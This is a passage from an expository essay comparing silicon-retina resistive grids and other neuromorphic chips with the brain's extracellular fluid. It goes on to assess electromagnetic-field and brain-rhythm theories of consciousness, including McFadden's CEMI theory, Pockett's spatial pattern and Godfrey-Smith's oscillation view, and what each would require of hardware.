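L(f) = L / √((√(1 + (2πfτ)²) + 1)/2)

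With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, a signal at 10 cycles a second travels almost as far as a steady one, with a length constant 96 per cent of L. The length constant falls to 52 per cent of L at 100 cycles a second and to 18 per cent at 1,000, which is roughly the time scale of a spike. The grid responds slowly largely because its resistance is high. Salt solution with the resistivity of brain tissue would settle within a few nanoseconds, so on the usual theory the fluid carries the fast and slow parts of a signal equally far.

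The fast parts of a spike fade with distance in brain recordings at least partly because of the neuron itself, so the fading alone doesn't show that tissue behaves like a grid. Fast currents pass easily through the capacitance of a cell's membrane, so they return to the fluid close to where they entered the cell. This puts the source and sink closer together, which weakens the potential far away. Researchers disagree about whether the tissue between cells also filters the signal. To match the usual theory, a grid would have to settle much faster than the neurons attached to it, whereas the silicon retina depends on a slow grid to respond to change.

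### The strength of the effect

In a silicon retina, the grid voltage affects the output as much as the sensor voltage does, because the output is the difference between the two. The extracellular field has a much weaker effect in cortex. Anastassiou and colleagues measured a shift of 0.16 millivolts, less than 1 per cent of what a resting neuron needs to fire.

This difference is the easiest for a designer to change, since an amplifier can be made weaker. But if a chip's coupling were as weak as the brain's, mismatch between transistors might hide the effect. In subthreshold operation, a 20 per cent mismatch between currents, the low end for Zaghloul and Boahen's transistors, corresponds to a gate error of about 6.5 millivolts, some forty times the shift in Anastassiou's neurons. The errors are constant, so averaging over time could reveal a small changing signal, but they would still leave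 some silicon neurons much closer to firing than others.

The strength of field effects depends on the tissue's structure. O'Reilly lists three conditions that favour them: high resistance in the extracellular fluid, uninsulated neurons packed closely together, and parallel alignment of those neurons. In one part of the hippocampus, the fluid takes up about 12 per cent of the volume around the cell bodies, compared with about 20 per cent in most brain tissue, so current has less room to flow.

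### What the retinal grids copy

The length constant is an error only if the grid is supposed to represent the extracellular fluid. The grids in the silicon retinas were built to copy horizontal cells joined by gap junctions, and a leaky sheet is the right model for those cells.

The fluid's counterpart on the chip is the substrate, the slab of silicon under the circuits. Mahowald writes that the sheet of horizontal cells has capacitance to the extracellular fluid across the cells' membranes, which makes it average signals over time. Her silicon grid likewise averages signals over time through its capacitance to the substrate. The substrate stays at a constant voltage, so the fluid carries no signal in the model.

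Boahen and Andreou also modeled the interiors of cells. They coupled their horizontal-cell grid more strongly than their cone grid because the gap junctions between real horizontal cells cover a larger area.

### An electrical route in the retina itself

The retina may nevertheless signal through the extracellular fluid where horizontal cells inhibit cones. Mahowald attributed this inhibition to GABA, a chemical transmitter, but drugs that block GABA's receptors leave much of it intact in fish. Researchers have since debated two other explanations.

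The electrical explanation depends on the shape of the synapse, where the tips of the horizontal cells lie inside a narrow pocket in the cone's terminal. Kamermans, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2001), in *Hemichannel-Mediated Inhibition in the Outer Retina*, proposed that current enters these tips through hemichannels, halves of gap junctions that open into the extracellular fluid. The current flows through the pocket to reach them, and the pocket's resistance makes the potential there slightly negative. Light on the surrounding cones makes the horizontal cells more negative inside, which draws in more current. This lowers the potential just outside the cone's membrane while the cone's interior hardly changes, so the membrane voltage rises, calcium channels open, and the cone releases more transmitter. Light on the cone itself reduces transmitter release, so the surround opposes the centre.

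Kamermans and colleagues found that a drug that blocks gap junctions and hemichannels also blocked the feedback in goldfish, but the drug affects other channels too, which weakens the evidence. *Synaptic Transmission from Horizontal Cells to Cones Is Impaired by Loss of Connexin Hemichannels* (Klaassen et al., 2011) gave stronger evidence by showing that zebrafish lacking one of the hemichannel proteins had weaker feedback, although some remained.

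According to the rival explanation, the signal is acidity. Acid makes the cone's calcium channels harder to open, so the cone releases more transmitter when the pocket becomes less acidic. Hirasawa and Kaneko (2003), in *pH Changes in the Invaginating Synaptic Cleft*, found that the feedback in newt retina disappeared when they added a strong buffer, which holds acidity constant. Supporters of the electrical explanation replied that the buffer can also make the inside of the horizontal cells more acidic and close their hemichannels. Wang, Holzhausen and Kramer (2014), in *Imaging an Optogenetic pH Sensor*, partly avoided this problem by attaching an acidity sensor to the cones' calcium channels in zebrafish. Acidity in the pocket changed with the horizontal cells' voltage, as the acidity explanation requires.

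Both mechanisms may operate. *Extracellular ATP Hydrolysis Inhibits Synaptic Transmission* (Vroman et al., 2014) separated the feedback into an electrical part with no measurable delay and a slower, acidity-dependent part with a time constant of about 200 milliseconds. Two mechanisms would help explain why removing a hemichannel protein weakens the feedback without abolishing it.

The silicon retina's grid does not represent the electrical step, even if that step is real. The signal still spreads sideways through gap junctions between horizontal cells, and the electrical step acts across a pocket less than a few micrometres wide. In the 1991 silicon retina, the counterpart of that step is the connection that carries the grid's average back to the light sensor. Mahowald built this connection with a capacitor, so a change in the grid's voltage shifts the sensor's operating point. This happens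 to resemble the electrical explanation, although she had GABA in mind. The pocket confines the current, as the hairs around a fruit fly's taste neurons do, so strong coupling there is little evidence of strong coupling in open cortex.

### What a faithful substitute would need

A circuit that stood in for the fluid of the cortex would need four properties:

- **A leak-free medium.** Current should leave the lattice only through the attached cells or at a distant outer edge, and the lattice should have three dimensions.
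- **Balanced sources.** Every silicon neuron should return to the lattice, at another node, all the current it takes from it.
- **Sensitivity to the local gradient.** A difference in potential along a neuron should change its membrane voltage, and so the timing of its spikes.
- **Back-action.** The neuron's response should alter the currents in the lattice, and through them the potential around other neurons.

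Two-compartment neurons like those of Park and colleagues are the simplest that could meet the last three requirements. Suppose a neuron has one compartment at each of two nodes, a membrane conductance m at each compartment, and an internal conductance k between them. If the potentials at the nodes differ by Δ, the membrane voltage rises at one end and falls at the other by

Δk/(m + 2k)

With Δ at 1 millivolt and k ten times m, the shift at each end is about 0.48 millivolts. If k is zero, the compartments are separate cells and the shift disappears. If both nodes rise by the same amount, the shift also disappears once the voltages have settled. This neuron therefore responds to the gradient but not to the overall level, which a pixel on a single node cannot do.

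The same wiring also lets the cell affect the lattice. A current of m times the shift enters the cell at one node and leaves at the other, so the cell acts as an extra path beside the lattice. When a synapse or a spike drives current through one compartment's membrane, the lattice carries the returning current. A designer would get all this by connecting the outside of each membrane circuit to its own node instead of to a common ground, which is the hardware equivalent of the textbook assumption that the potential outside a neuron is always zero.

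Simulations often leave out part of this loop too. Bingham and colleagues note that earlier models included the electrode's field acting on the neurons, but not the neurons' currents flowing back into the tissue. They developed a method for modeling those currents as a step towards closing the loop. Farzad and colleagues' model also runs only from electrode to tissue to neurons, because its purpose is to find how much current a stimulator needs.

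Even a correctly wired grid would have a noticeable effect only if some of the chip's neurons were close to firing. O'Reilly worked on slices of dentate gyrus, whose cells are parallel and tightly packed, and blocked chemical synapses by using a solution without added calcium. A neighbouring region of the hippocampus readily produces seizure-like bursts in these conditions, but the dentate gyrus rarely does. When O'Reilly applied a field that brought the dentate cells closer to firing, stimulating their axons produced bursts in all 24 trials. Stronger fields set off bursts without any other stimulus. The tissue already had the geometry for field effects, but its cells had been too far from threshold.

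### How the chips compare

None of the chips meets all four requirements.

| Chip | Leak-free medium | Each element returns its own current | Responds to the local gradient | Back-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mead and Mahowald's 1988 retina | No | No | No; output follows the curvature | No; the grid cannot affect the sensors |
| Mahowald's 1991 retina | No | No | No | Yes; the grid shifts the sensors, which change the current they supply |
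| Diffusor retina | No membrane leak in the simplified equations, but horizontal cells remove current nearby | No | No | Yes; cones and horizontal cells affect each other |
| Braindrop, mesh | No | No | No | Only through digital routing |
| Neurotrope 1, honeycomb lattice | No | No | Partly; growth cones move up the gradient, but their voltage does not follow it | Partly; active growth cones remove charge |

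The feedback in the two later retinas is real back-action, but each pixel still connects to a grid at a single node, so it has no second end through which to return current and no length along which a voltage gradient could act. Braindrop is further from matching the list, because a long-reaching medium would make its neurons' mixtures of inputs more alike.

Neurotrope 1 comes closest to reproducing sensitivity to the gradient, because its growth cones compare the charge at neighbouring nodes. But Taba and Boahen designed the lattice for a chemical that the surroundings remove, so charge drains away even when no cell is active. A firing neuron also releases charge equally on all sides, so it would have no direction as a source even if it took back the same amount.

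To turn this design into a model of the fluid, a builder would have to remove the drains, extend the lattice to three dimensions, and connect each neuron to it at two or more separate points. Each neuron circuit would also have to measure its membrane voltage relative to the lattice.

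## Views on which the electromagnetic field is conscious

A three-dimensional resistive grid with two-ended silicon neurons could copy the electrical potential in the brain's extracellular fluid and its effect on cells. On field views, that might still not be enough for consciousness, because a machine would need the right electromagnetic field as well as the right circuits. Chandaria and colleagues treat such theories as constraints on what can physically realise a mind.

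Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues, in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness* (2025), reviewed 21 theories that treat a field as a real physical object and make it central to consciousness. They examined how each theory answers seven questions, including what the minimum condition for an experience is and where one experience stops and another begins. They scored how detailed the answers were from 0 to 5, but did not score their credibility. Sixteen theories give a specific mechanism for at least one question, and none gives one for more than three. No theory has passed a direct experimental test.

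The reviewers are sympathetic to field theories. Two of them have proposed an addition to such theories, and the Institute of Noetic Sciences' *why artificial consciousness matters* lists the review as a joint winner of a 2025 prize. Their sympathy gives weight to their view that even the best-developed theories are not ready to be used to assess or design a conscious machine. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, say that electromagnetic field theories make speculative assumptions and "remain highly controversial". McFadden (2023), in *Consciousness*, accepts that the theories are controversial and that neurobiologists and philosophers often ignore them.

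### McFadden's loop from firing to field and back

Johnjoe McFadden, of the University of Surrey, proposed the conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) field theory to solve the binding problem, which is how a person sees one object when separate parts of the brain process its colour, shape and motion. McFadden thinks that no arrangement of separate cells can explain this, but that a field can, because it is a single thing spread through the whole brain.

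*Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* describes a loop with three stages. When neurons fire in synchrony, their fields add up and write the information they represent into the brain's field, whereas the fields of neurons that fire out of step mostly cancel. Neurons that fire together can still represent different things, such as the colour red and the note middle C, because their different locations affect the field's shape differently.

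The field then integrates the new information with what it already contains, through what McFadden calls constructive and destructive interference. Finally, neurons that are close to firing detect the result through voltage-gated ion channels and pass it on to the muscles. McFadden identifies this last stage with free will.

On McFadden's theory, everything else the brain does is nonconscious and runs through synapses. Many such processes can run at once, which is why a person can cycle and whistle a tune without attending to either. But nobody can do long division while chatting with a friend. McFadden explains this limit by arguing that the brain has many circuits but only one field, so new information mixes with whatever is already there.

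The potentials from different neurons add at each point in the brain, as the contributions of light sensors do in a silicon retina's grid. They can't form the pattern of crests and troughs that the word "interference" suggests, because at 40 cycles a second an electromagnetic wave in brain tissue has a wavelength of about 900 metres, far longer than a head. Adding is all the field can do by itself, because weak fields pass through one another unchanged. Neurons have to carry out any step that depends on comparing two patterns or on whether a total exceeds a limit.

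This also weakens the explanation of why people think one thought at a time. Many radio stations share one electromagnetic field, and a receiver can pick out any of them, so signals that share a field do not have to occur one at a time.

The evidence for ephaptic coupling gives the reading stage some support, mostly for small shifts in spike timing. McFadden adds an argument from brain–computer interfaces, which record electrical potentials at the scalp and use them to move an artificial limb. In *Integrating information in the brain’s EM field*, he says that the same loop exists in everyone. The interface's success shows that the field contains usable information, but an engineer built the part that reads the field, so it remains open whether neurons use that information. The paper also makes a riskier prediction, that radio-frequency or microwave fields of the right shape should strengthen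 or suppress a person's response to a stimulus. Nobody had tested this when the paper was published in 2020.

For hardware to have what McFadden calls consciousness, its electromagnetic field must meet two conditions. The field must carry complex information, which rules out the strong but simple rhythm of an epileptic seizure, and it must change what the system does. According to Percy and colleagues, a system that meets only the first condition has a minimal awareness.

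### Pockett's spatial pattern

Susan Pockett proposed a field theory in 2002, the same year as McFadden and independently of him. On her view, an experience is an electromagnetic field with a particular shape in space. In her 2012 version, as Percy and colleagues describe it, the charge in a conscious region of cortex follows the pattern negative, positive, neutral, positive, and the signal power must be at least 50 microvolts squared per hertz at frequencies between 1 and 100 hertz.

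The theory also holds that a visual signal is unconscious on its first pass through the middle layer of visual cortex. Awareness requires a feedback loop that ends in the outermost layer, where it produces strong local potentials. The reviewers gave this account 4 out of 5 for detail, the highest score any theory received on any question.

In Pockett's theory, the conscious field need not cause anything. When a person sees red and says so, their brain has a field of the right shape, but their neurons produce the words. This protects the theory from the objection that the brain's fields are too weak to affect neurons. But it is then hard to explain why natural selection would have produced ever more complex experiences, or how people come to talk about experiences that have no influence on speech.

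The claim that the field is the experience but has no effects also creates a problem for Pockett's own proposed experiment. She suggests using electrodes to cancel the local potentials in a patch of cortex without disturbing the firing of its neurons. If the field has no effects, the neurons will produce the same report of what the person sees as before. If the report changes, the field must have had an effect. Neither result could confirm the claim.

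Pockett's condition would be easier for a machine to meet than McFadden's, because it doesn't require a loop. Electrodes in a tank of salt water could play back a recorded pattern, and the tank would apparently have the experience, although nothing in it perceives or decides anything. A chip designer could likewise set four neighbouring strips of nodes to negative, positive, neutral and positive voltages. Whether this would meet Pockett's condition depends on whether the pattern must have the size, depth and surroundings it has in cortex. Her figures come from the brain, so they don't establish what would be required in a different material.

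### Where one experience ends

If a field joins the contents of an experience, something must also stop it from joining everything. Two people in the same room do not share one experience, and a brain usually seems to contain one subject rather than one for each cell. In *Don't forget the boundary problem!* (2023), Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy argue that theories of consciousness have neglected this problem, and that the topology of the electromagnetic field could solve it.

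Most field theories draw the boundary with a threshold. In McFadden's, the conscious field extends as far as the neurons whose combined field is strong and synchronised enough to stand out from the background. Percy and colleagues, who include both Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, point out three costs of this:

- A change in the background noise could make a system conscious or unconscious while the system itself stayed the same.
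- Noise fluctuates, so parts of a supposedly unified field would keep dropping in and out.
- An absolute threshold would avoid both problems, but then the theorist has to explain why one point on a continuous scale matters and its neighbours do not.

Topology is the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a region is in one piece. These properties can't change gradually, so they could mark an exact boundary. For example, if two positive charges are equal, the field lines that start at one never cross the plane halfway between them, so every line belongs to one charge or the other, however weak the field becomes.

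An exact boundary can still depend on its surroundings. If a single positive charge sits in a uniform background field, its own field lines fill a region with a sharp edge. On one side, the edge lies where the two fields cancel. Doubling the background field brings that point about 30 per cent closer to the charge, although the charge itself has not changed. Such regions are also very common, since every ion in the brain has its own field. A topological theory therefore needs a rule for which boundaries matter and at what scale.

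Percy and colleagues suggest looking for hardware in which the topological structures in the field support the machine's computation, shape its results, and are available to the machine in its own control loops. They think today's analogue, neuromorphic (brain-inspired) and quantum computers would not typically qualify. A field can have any number of sharp boundaries that the circuit does not use.

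### McFadden's three-layer machine

In his 2025 paper, McFadden sketches a three-layer computer that his theory predicts would be conscious. The first layer is ordinary digital logic or a neural network, whose parts also generate fields. Those fields combine in the second layer, and the third feeds the result back to the logic, so that the state of the field changes what the gates do.

McFadden calls the architecture "very sketchy" and gives no dimensions, frequencies or field strengths. For the second layer he suggests antennas embedded in the logic circuits, adjustable waveguides and engineered materials that steer electromagnetic waves. For the third he suggests transistors sensitive to the surrounding field. He expects outside interference to be a problem, which might require shielding and error correction, and he doesn't know how such a machine would learn.

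The second layer would also work differently from the brain. For a whole wavelength to fit into a chip one centimetre across, the waves would have to oscillate roughly 10 to 30 billion times a second, depending on the material. The chip would then have real wave interference, which the brain's slow fields lack. It might make a good analogue computer, but its success would provide little evidence about whether brains compute with fields.

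McFadden thinks Adrian Thompson's team at the University of Sussex may already have produced field-based computing by accident. The team used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections users can reconfigure. They started with random configurations, kept those slightly better at telling two tones apart, and repeated the process for 5,000 generations. The final circuit did the task well. Some components had no wired connection to the input or the output, yet removing them made the circuit worse. According to *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, the team concluded that evolution had probably exploited electromagnetic coupling between components.

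Electromagnetic coupling is one possible explanation, but components on a chip also share a power supply and a slab of silicon, and they warm each other. A component with no signal wires can draw current and so slightly change its neighbours' supply voltage. Removing it would stop all of these effects together, so the removal alone can't identify which one mattered. Even if the coupling was electromagnetic, it may have been the ordinary kind between adjacent wires rather than a field that integrates the activity of a whole chip. The experiment does show that a search process can use physical effects that no designer put in the circuit diagram.

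### Hales's artificial tissue

Colin Hales, a neuroscientist and engineer at the University of Melbourne, rejects both digital and neuromorphic chips and wants an inorganic chip with the brain's own signalling physics. *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* proposes such a device and predicts that a large enough version would produce electrical and magnetic signals like those recorded from the head. It promises first results from a prototype "over the coming years".

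By this standard, a resistive grid fails. Hales (2022), in a mailing-list post titled *Neuromorphic Chips*, says that neuromorphic hardware implements a model of the brain's signals and involves none of the brain's signalling physics. He also reported that he was building a patch of artificial membrane with a single ion channel, at more than 50,000 times life size, which he expected to end the argument that year.

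Hales does not appear to have published any results from it. In December 2024, he wrote that no inorganic replica of the brain existed, and in August 2025 he still described artificial brain tissue as missing. In *Can computers ever be conscious?*, Hunt interviews him about his theory and introduces him as the developer of such chips, but no one has yet published a working chip.

The scale model also raises the question of what counts as replicating physics. At 50,000 times life size, a membrane about 5 nanometres thick would be a quarter of a millimetre thick. With the usual 70 millivolts across it, the field inside would keep its shape but weaken from 14 million volts per metre to 280. Hales could raise the voltage to 3,500 volts to compensate, or argue that only the shape matters. The choice also matters for a full-size machine, because at this scale a cell body 20 micrometres wide would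 be a metre across.

### How strong is strong enough?

For McFadden's theory, Percy and colleagues give a threshold of 2 to 4 volts per metre for a field that affects behaviour. A resistive grid easily exceeds this. If two nodes 75 micrometres apart differ by 10 millivolts, the average field between them is about 130 volts per metre. But many other things also exceed the threshold, as a few typical values show.

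| Location | Voltage and distance | Field, in volts per metre |
|---|---|---|
| McFadden's threshold | | 2 to 4 |
| Neighbouring nodes of a resistive grid | 10 millivolts over 75 micrometres | About 130 |
| Neighbouring wires on a digital chip | 1 volt over 100 nanometres | 10 million |
| Membrane of a resting neuron | 70 millivolts over 5 nanometres | 14 million |
| Insulator beneath a transistor's gate | 0.5 volts over 20 nanometres | 25 million |

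McFadden cannot mean that field strength alone matters. By that measure, a digital chip would be a far better candidate for consciousness than a resistive grid, but he thinks digital computers are not conscious.

Percy and colleagues trace the threshold to the field strength that affects neurons in the human brain. They argue that for any other system, the threshold has to be restated in terms of the field's influence on the system's working parts. An engineer would list every component that affects the output and every field in the system, then look for cases where a field's strength changes what a component does. Whether a field meets the threshold could be a matter of degree, since a very weak field might trigger one neuron that is about to fire without affecting billions of others.

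The electromagnetic field is easier to calculate for a chip than for a brain. Six numbers describe the field at any point, three for its electric part and three for its magnetic part, and engineers can calculate them from the chip's layout. McFadden's theory would also need a measure of complexity. Percy and colleagues list several candidates, including how varied the field is across space and how unpredictable it is over time, but McFadden has not chosen among them.

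### The case for a grid, and the case against

A resistive grid arguably meets the restated threshold. *Neural Circuits, Microtubule Processing, Brain’s Electromagnetic Field* notes that an electromagnetic field surrounds any conductor that carries a current, and currents flow throughout a working grid. The charge on the grid's nodes forms a smoothed copy of the image, so its field carries fairly complex information. By McFadden's lower standard, that might make a silicon retina minimally aware.

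Electric fields also control the chip's transistors. An insulator separates a transistor's gate from its channel, so the gate acts on the channel through a field rather than a steady current. In the diffusor retina, the activity of the horizontal-cell grid sets the gate voltages that control how signals spread between cones. Light on many pixels therefore changes these voltages, which change the fields in the transistors and so change how other signals travel. This resembles McFadden's loop of writing, integrating and reading.

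Every transistor in a pocket calculator also works by the same kind of field. Percy and colleagues conclude that all three theories they examined most closely, including McFadden's, rule out complex consciousness in modern digital computers. To keep that result, the restated threshold has to exclude a field that acts only inside one component. It should require the combined field of many parts, spreading through the space they share, to change what at least one of them does.

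On that version, the grid is a poor substitute for the brain's field. A gate's field is almost entirely confined to an insulator tens of nanometres thick, and information from other pixels reaches the gate as a voltage on a wire. A designer could double the distance between pixels and lengthen the wires, or put grounded metal between the pixels, while keeping each node's resistance and capacitance the same. The field around the nodes would change greatly, but the grid would compute the same average. In brain tissue, by contrast, moving two pieces of a hippocampal slice several hundred micrometres apart stopped waves from crossing between them.

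The chip's construction weakens the shared field further. If a node's wiring lies 1 micrometre above the substrate, opposite charge collects in the silicon beneath it. This charge reduces the node's field at the surface of the substrate 75 micrometres away to about 3 per cent of what it would otherwise be. The magnetic field is even less promising, because a wire carrying 1 nanoampere produces about 3 picoteslas at that distance, less than a ten-millionth of the Earth's magnetic field.

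Diffusor networks have an additional problem. In a resistor, an electric field pushes charge along the conductor. Charge crosses a diffusor by diffusion instead, so the field along the channel contributes very little to the current, and the gate's field does not carry the signal between nodes either.

The voltage between two nodes is the electric field added up along a path between them, so a field theorist could reply that a signal carried by voltages is already carried by a field. This is equally true of the calculator. If any field that accompanies a voltage counts, every circuit qualifies, including the grid. An ordinary resistive grid does not qualify if the field must be shared and have effects of its own.

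The unintended cross-talk on Zaghloul and Boahen's retina chip comes closer to meeting that narrower condition. It may have travelled through a shared field, but it could also have travelled through the power supply or the substrate, as in Thompson's circuit.

To satisfy McFadden, a designer could replace the resistors with a solid block of conducting material and let silicon neurons pass current into it at many points. The potential would then vary continuously through the block, and moving two neurons apart would change their influence on each other. If the neurons were sensitive to the local gradient, the machine would have a shared electric field that acts on them. The signal would still travel as current through matter, as it does in brain fluid.

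### Is a field more unified than a circuit?

The case for preferring fields to circuits depends on McFadden's claim that "EM fields are always unified". He compares the brain's field with gravity. Just as a person's weight depends on the mass of the whole planet, he says, the field at one neuron's membrane integrates information from all the neurons that fire in synchrony.

However, we can infer very little from a person's weight about how the planet's mass is arranged, because different arrangements can produce the same total, just as 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 both equal 8. Likewise, the field at a single point in the brain is only six numbers, which can't contain everything that millions of neurons represent. Nearby cells also dominate the potential at that point. A source-sink pair 100 millimetres away contributes only a ten-thousandth as much as an equal pair 1 millimetre away.

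A resistive grid also integrates in this sense, since every sensor contributes to the voltage at each node. If the brain's field is more unified than a grid, it must be because the field is one physical object rather than a set of parts that affect each other.

Physics describes the electromagnetic field as a single field throughout the universe, which fills the space between two people as well as the space inside each head. If belonging to one field were enough to unify an experience, everyone would share the same experience. A rock and a digital computer would also be unified in the required sense.

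One reply is that separate brains hardly affect each other's fields. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review, reports a suggestion that conducting fluid keeps outside fields from disturbing the brain's own. By the usual formula for a conducting sphere, a field of 1,000 volts per metre outside the head, alternating 50 times a second, produces only about 0.00003 volts per metre inside. The skull's contents are therefore well isolated from slow electric fields. But isolation is a matter of degree, so relying on it brings back the threshold that the appeal to a unified field was supposed to make unnecessary.

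Another reply is that the field is everywhere, but its arrangement determines whether it is conscious. Hales and Ericson (2022), in *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, list a car, a computer and a pile of dirt among the things that consist almost entirely of electromagnetic fields. Kitchener and Hales (2022), in *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don't Think, About Consciousness*, say the same of the heart and the pancreas, and hold that only the brain's configuration produces a point of view. They admit that nobody knows which configurations do so and treat this as a secondary issue, but it is the main issue for judging a chip. If only arrangement matters, being a field is no advantage over being a circuit, since a circuit has an arrangement too.

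McFadden's more radical answer, as Percy and colleagues report it, is that experience is unified because the field has no extension in space or time from its own frame of reference. The idea seems to come from the way relativity treats light, but in relativity, light has no frame of reference of its own. In any case, the brain's slow fields stay around the currents that produce them rather than travelling as light does, and researchers can measure how they vary from one millimetre to the next.

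Topology remains the most promising reply, since it could divide one universal field into separate regions without a threshold. It also depends on the field being a real object whose shape has its own effects. If fields are only a convenient way to describe how particles behave, their boundaries are only part of that description. Percy and colleagues acknowledge that physicists still dispute whether fields are real, and chose to review only theories that treat them as real.

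## Views on which large-scale electrical rhythms matter

A theory can give the brain's large-scale electrical activity a role in consciousness without claiming that the electromagnetic field itself is conscious. Godfrey-Smith thinks that felt experience probably depends on how nervous systems combine spiking networks with slower, large-scale oscillations, in which ions move back and forth across cell membranes. Spikes and oscillations influence each other, but he holds that the oscillations are more than the spiking viewed at a larger scale. Parts of a computer can physically affect one another in the same pattern as spiking cells do, but he knows of no present hardware with anything like the oscillations.

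Ordinary processors have a chip-wide rhythm, a clock signal that sets when their circuits switch. But this rhythm doesn't depend on the values the circuits calculate, whereas spikes continually change the brain's oscillations.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, connects this activity to what experience is like. At any moment, a person's experience includes what they are attending to, but also their mood, their energy level and how their body feels. Brain activity has a similar form if large-scale patterns are always under way and many influences modify them at once. He offers this likeness only as a suggestion, and it can at most indicate where to look, because the weather over a continent also fits the description. He also holds that a conscious system needs a point of view, which animals get from sensing, acting and the processing that links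 the two.

### Evidence from flies

The most detailed evidence that Godfrey-Smith cites comes from Bruno van Swinderen's work on fruit flies. In an early experiment, the researchers moved an object through a fly's visual field and recorded two responses in its brain, one at 20 to 30 cycles a second (the beta range) and one slower. The beta response depended on the object's shape and on whether the fly associated it with a reward, as one would expect of attention, but not on the object's contrast with the background. The slower response showed the opposite pattern. When the fly entered a sleep-like state, the beta response shrank greatly, but the slower one did not.

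A later experiment, led by Martyna Grabowska, used two objects that flickered at different rates. When a fly attends to an object, that object's flicker rate appears in its brain activity, so the researchers could tell which object the fly was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. The researchers associated the smaller object with reward by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain. The fly then attended to the smaller object more often, and its beta oscillations synchronized with that object's flicker.

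Beta oscillations therefore follow a fly's attention even when an experimenter redirects it. But the researchers changed the reward, not the oscillations, so the experiment can't show whether the oscillations help direct attention or just accompany it. Godfrey-Smith concedes that manipulating the oscillations directly would be more convincing.

### Could the rhythms be by-products?

Many neuroscientists think the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms are by-products of more important activity. Nerve cells may oscillate simply because of how they are built, and oscillators that affect each other tend to fall into step, as pendulum clocks do. On this view, the rhythms change between sleep and waking because the more important activity changes, and Godfrey-Smith compares them to the hum of an old computer. A milder view is that the rhythms help in some way, such as by keeping activity from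 getting out of control, but play no part in thought or feeling.

Bees, flies and octopuses have such rhythms, and so, in a simple form, do jellyfish-like animals that are probably not conscious. This range seems at first to favour the objection. Godfrey-Smith replies that the rhythms are also linked to sleep, anaesthesia and attention in animals whose brains have very different layouts. This makes it unlikely that the links are an accident of the human cortex. However, a by-product of attention would accompany attention in every species, so the comparison does not rule out the by-product view.

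Experiments that alter a rhythm are more informative. Godfrey-Smith cites work in which people did better at memory tasks when a device on the scalp made a slow oscillation more synchronous. This suggests that rhythms do something, but they may only play a supporting role, and better memory is not a change in experience. The device also shifts the voltages of individual neurons, which changes when they spike, so the improvement may not have come from the rhythm itself.

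The philosopher Ned Block has objected that if large-scale rhythms mattered to consciousness, flickering electric lights should noticeably disturb it. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open. Part of the answer may be that mains lighting flickers 100 or 120 times a second, well above the beta range. A slower strobe light, at around ten flashes a second, does make many people see colours and geometric patterns with their eyes closed. But the flashes also directly drive spiking in the visual system, so this does not isolate the effect of the rhythm.

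### Shared resonance

Godfrey-Smith claims only that rhythms are probably part of the basis of experience. Hunt and Schooler (2019), in *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem*, give them a much larger role. They start from panpsychism, the view that all matter has at least a rudimentary mind, and ask how tiny minds could combine into a single one. They argue that everything oscillates, that nearby things fall into step if they are coupled strongly enough, and that their minds combine when this happens. A shared rhythm lets the parts exchange energy and information much faster. The parts of a boulder or a pile of sand do not fall into step this way, so boulders and sand piles remain "mere aggregates" of rudimentary minds.

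A standard model of two weakly coupled oscillators shows what "strong enough" means. If their natural frequencies are f₁ and f₂, and φ is how far the first has moved ahead of the second in its cycle, then

dφ/dt = 2π(f₁ − f₂) − 2πK sin φ

where K is the strength of the coupling. The oscillators lock together only if K is at least as large as the difference between f₁ and f₂. At 21 and 20 cycles a second, a K of 2 locks them, with the faster one a twelfth of a cycle ahead. If K is 0.5, each still affects the other's timing, but the faster one keeps pulling away. Rebollo and colleagues' cut slices of cortex behaved like the weaker case, since one half shifted the other's rhythm without locking to it. On Hunt and Schooler's theory, the halves would not have combined.

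Hunt and Schooler's own figures don't support their claim that exchange becomes faster by switching from electrochemical signals to electromagnetic fields. They list pulses along axons at 80 to 120 metres a second and the influence of weak electric fields at 0.1 metres a second. The second figure is so low because it includes the time cells take to respond, which is part of any exchange between cells.

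Hunt and Schooler also propose that the size of a combined mind depends on how far a signal travels in one cycle. By their figures, gamma waves cover 25 centimetres, more than the length of a brain, and beta waves cover less than one. Their figure for vibrations in a protein inside cells implies a speed about 10,000 times that of light. The rule would also seem to apply to the generators of a mains electricity network, which turn in step at 50 cycles a second while electrical signals between them travel several thousand kilometres per cycle. Hunt and Schooler could answer that the generators' shared rhythm does not increase their exchange of information enough, but testing that answer would require specifying how large the increase has to be.

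In *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, Hunt describes electromagnetic fields as the main seat of consciousness, reasoning that electromagnetism is the dominant force at the scale of living things. Hunt applies the theory to all physical structures, so under this theory a chip's material does not rule out consciousness.

### Computation without a separate software level

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru include rhythms in a broader claim about how brains compute. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) sets out three properties that they think distinguish brains from computers:

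- Brains combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage, chemical concentration and electric field, and each shapes the other.
- No clean line separates an algorithm from the physical processes that carry it out, because causes run between ion channels, dendrites, circuits and the whole brain.
- A limited energy supply shapes what the brain can compute, as well as how fast it can do so.

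Some neurons never spike and pass on graded voltages instead. In the talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, credited to Milinkovic and Aru, Milinkovic cites findings from the 1990s that such signals can carry more information per second than trains of spikes, and says that they use less energy. A single non-spiking neuron combines discrete inputs from many spiking neurons into one continuous signal, so the choice of signal, the scale of the activity and the energy use are hard to treat separately.

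Milinkovic and his colleagues have also tried to measure how strongly the brain's large-scale patterns of activity depend on its fine-scale activity. Their measure was higher in waking people than in people under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, while ketamine preserved or even raised it in some cases. That fits the dreamlike experiences people often report under ketamine. The sleep results fit less well, because the measure was high in the first, drowsy stage of sleep but lower in REM sleep, when people have some of their most vivid dreams. It may therefore reflect wakefulness or drowsiness more closely than consciousness.

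Milinkovic and Aru hold that the three properties may be necessary for consciousness but are not sufficient. Milinkovic suggests that suitable hardware might be neuromorphic, fluid-based or field-based, but leaves the question open.

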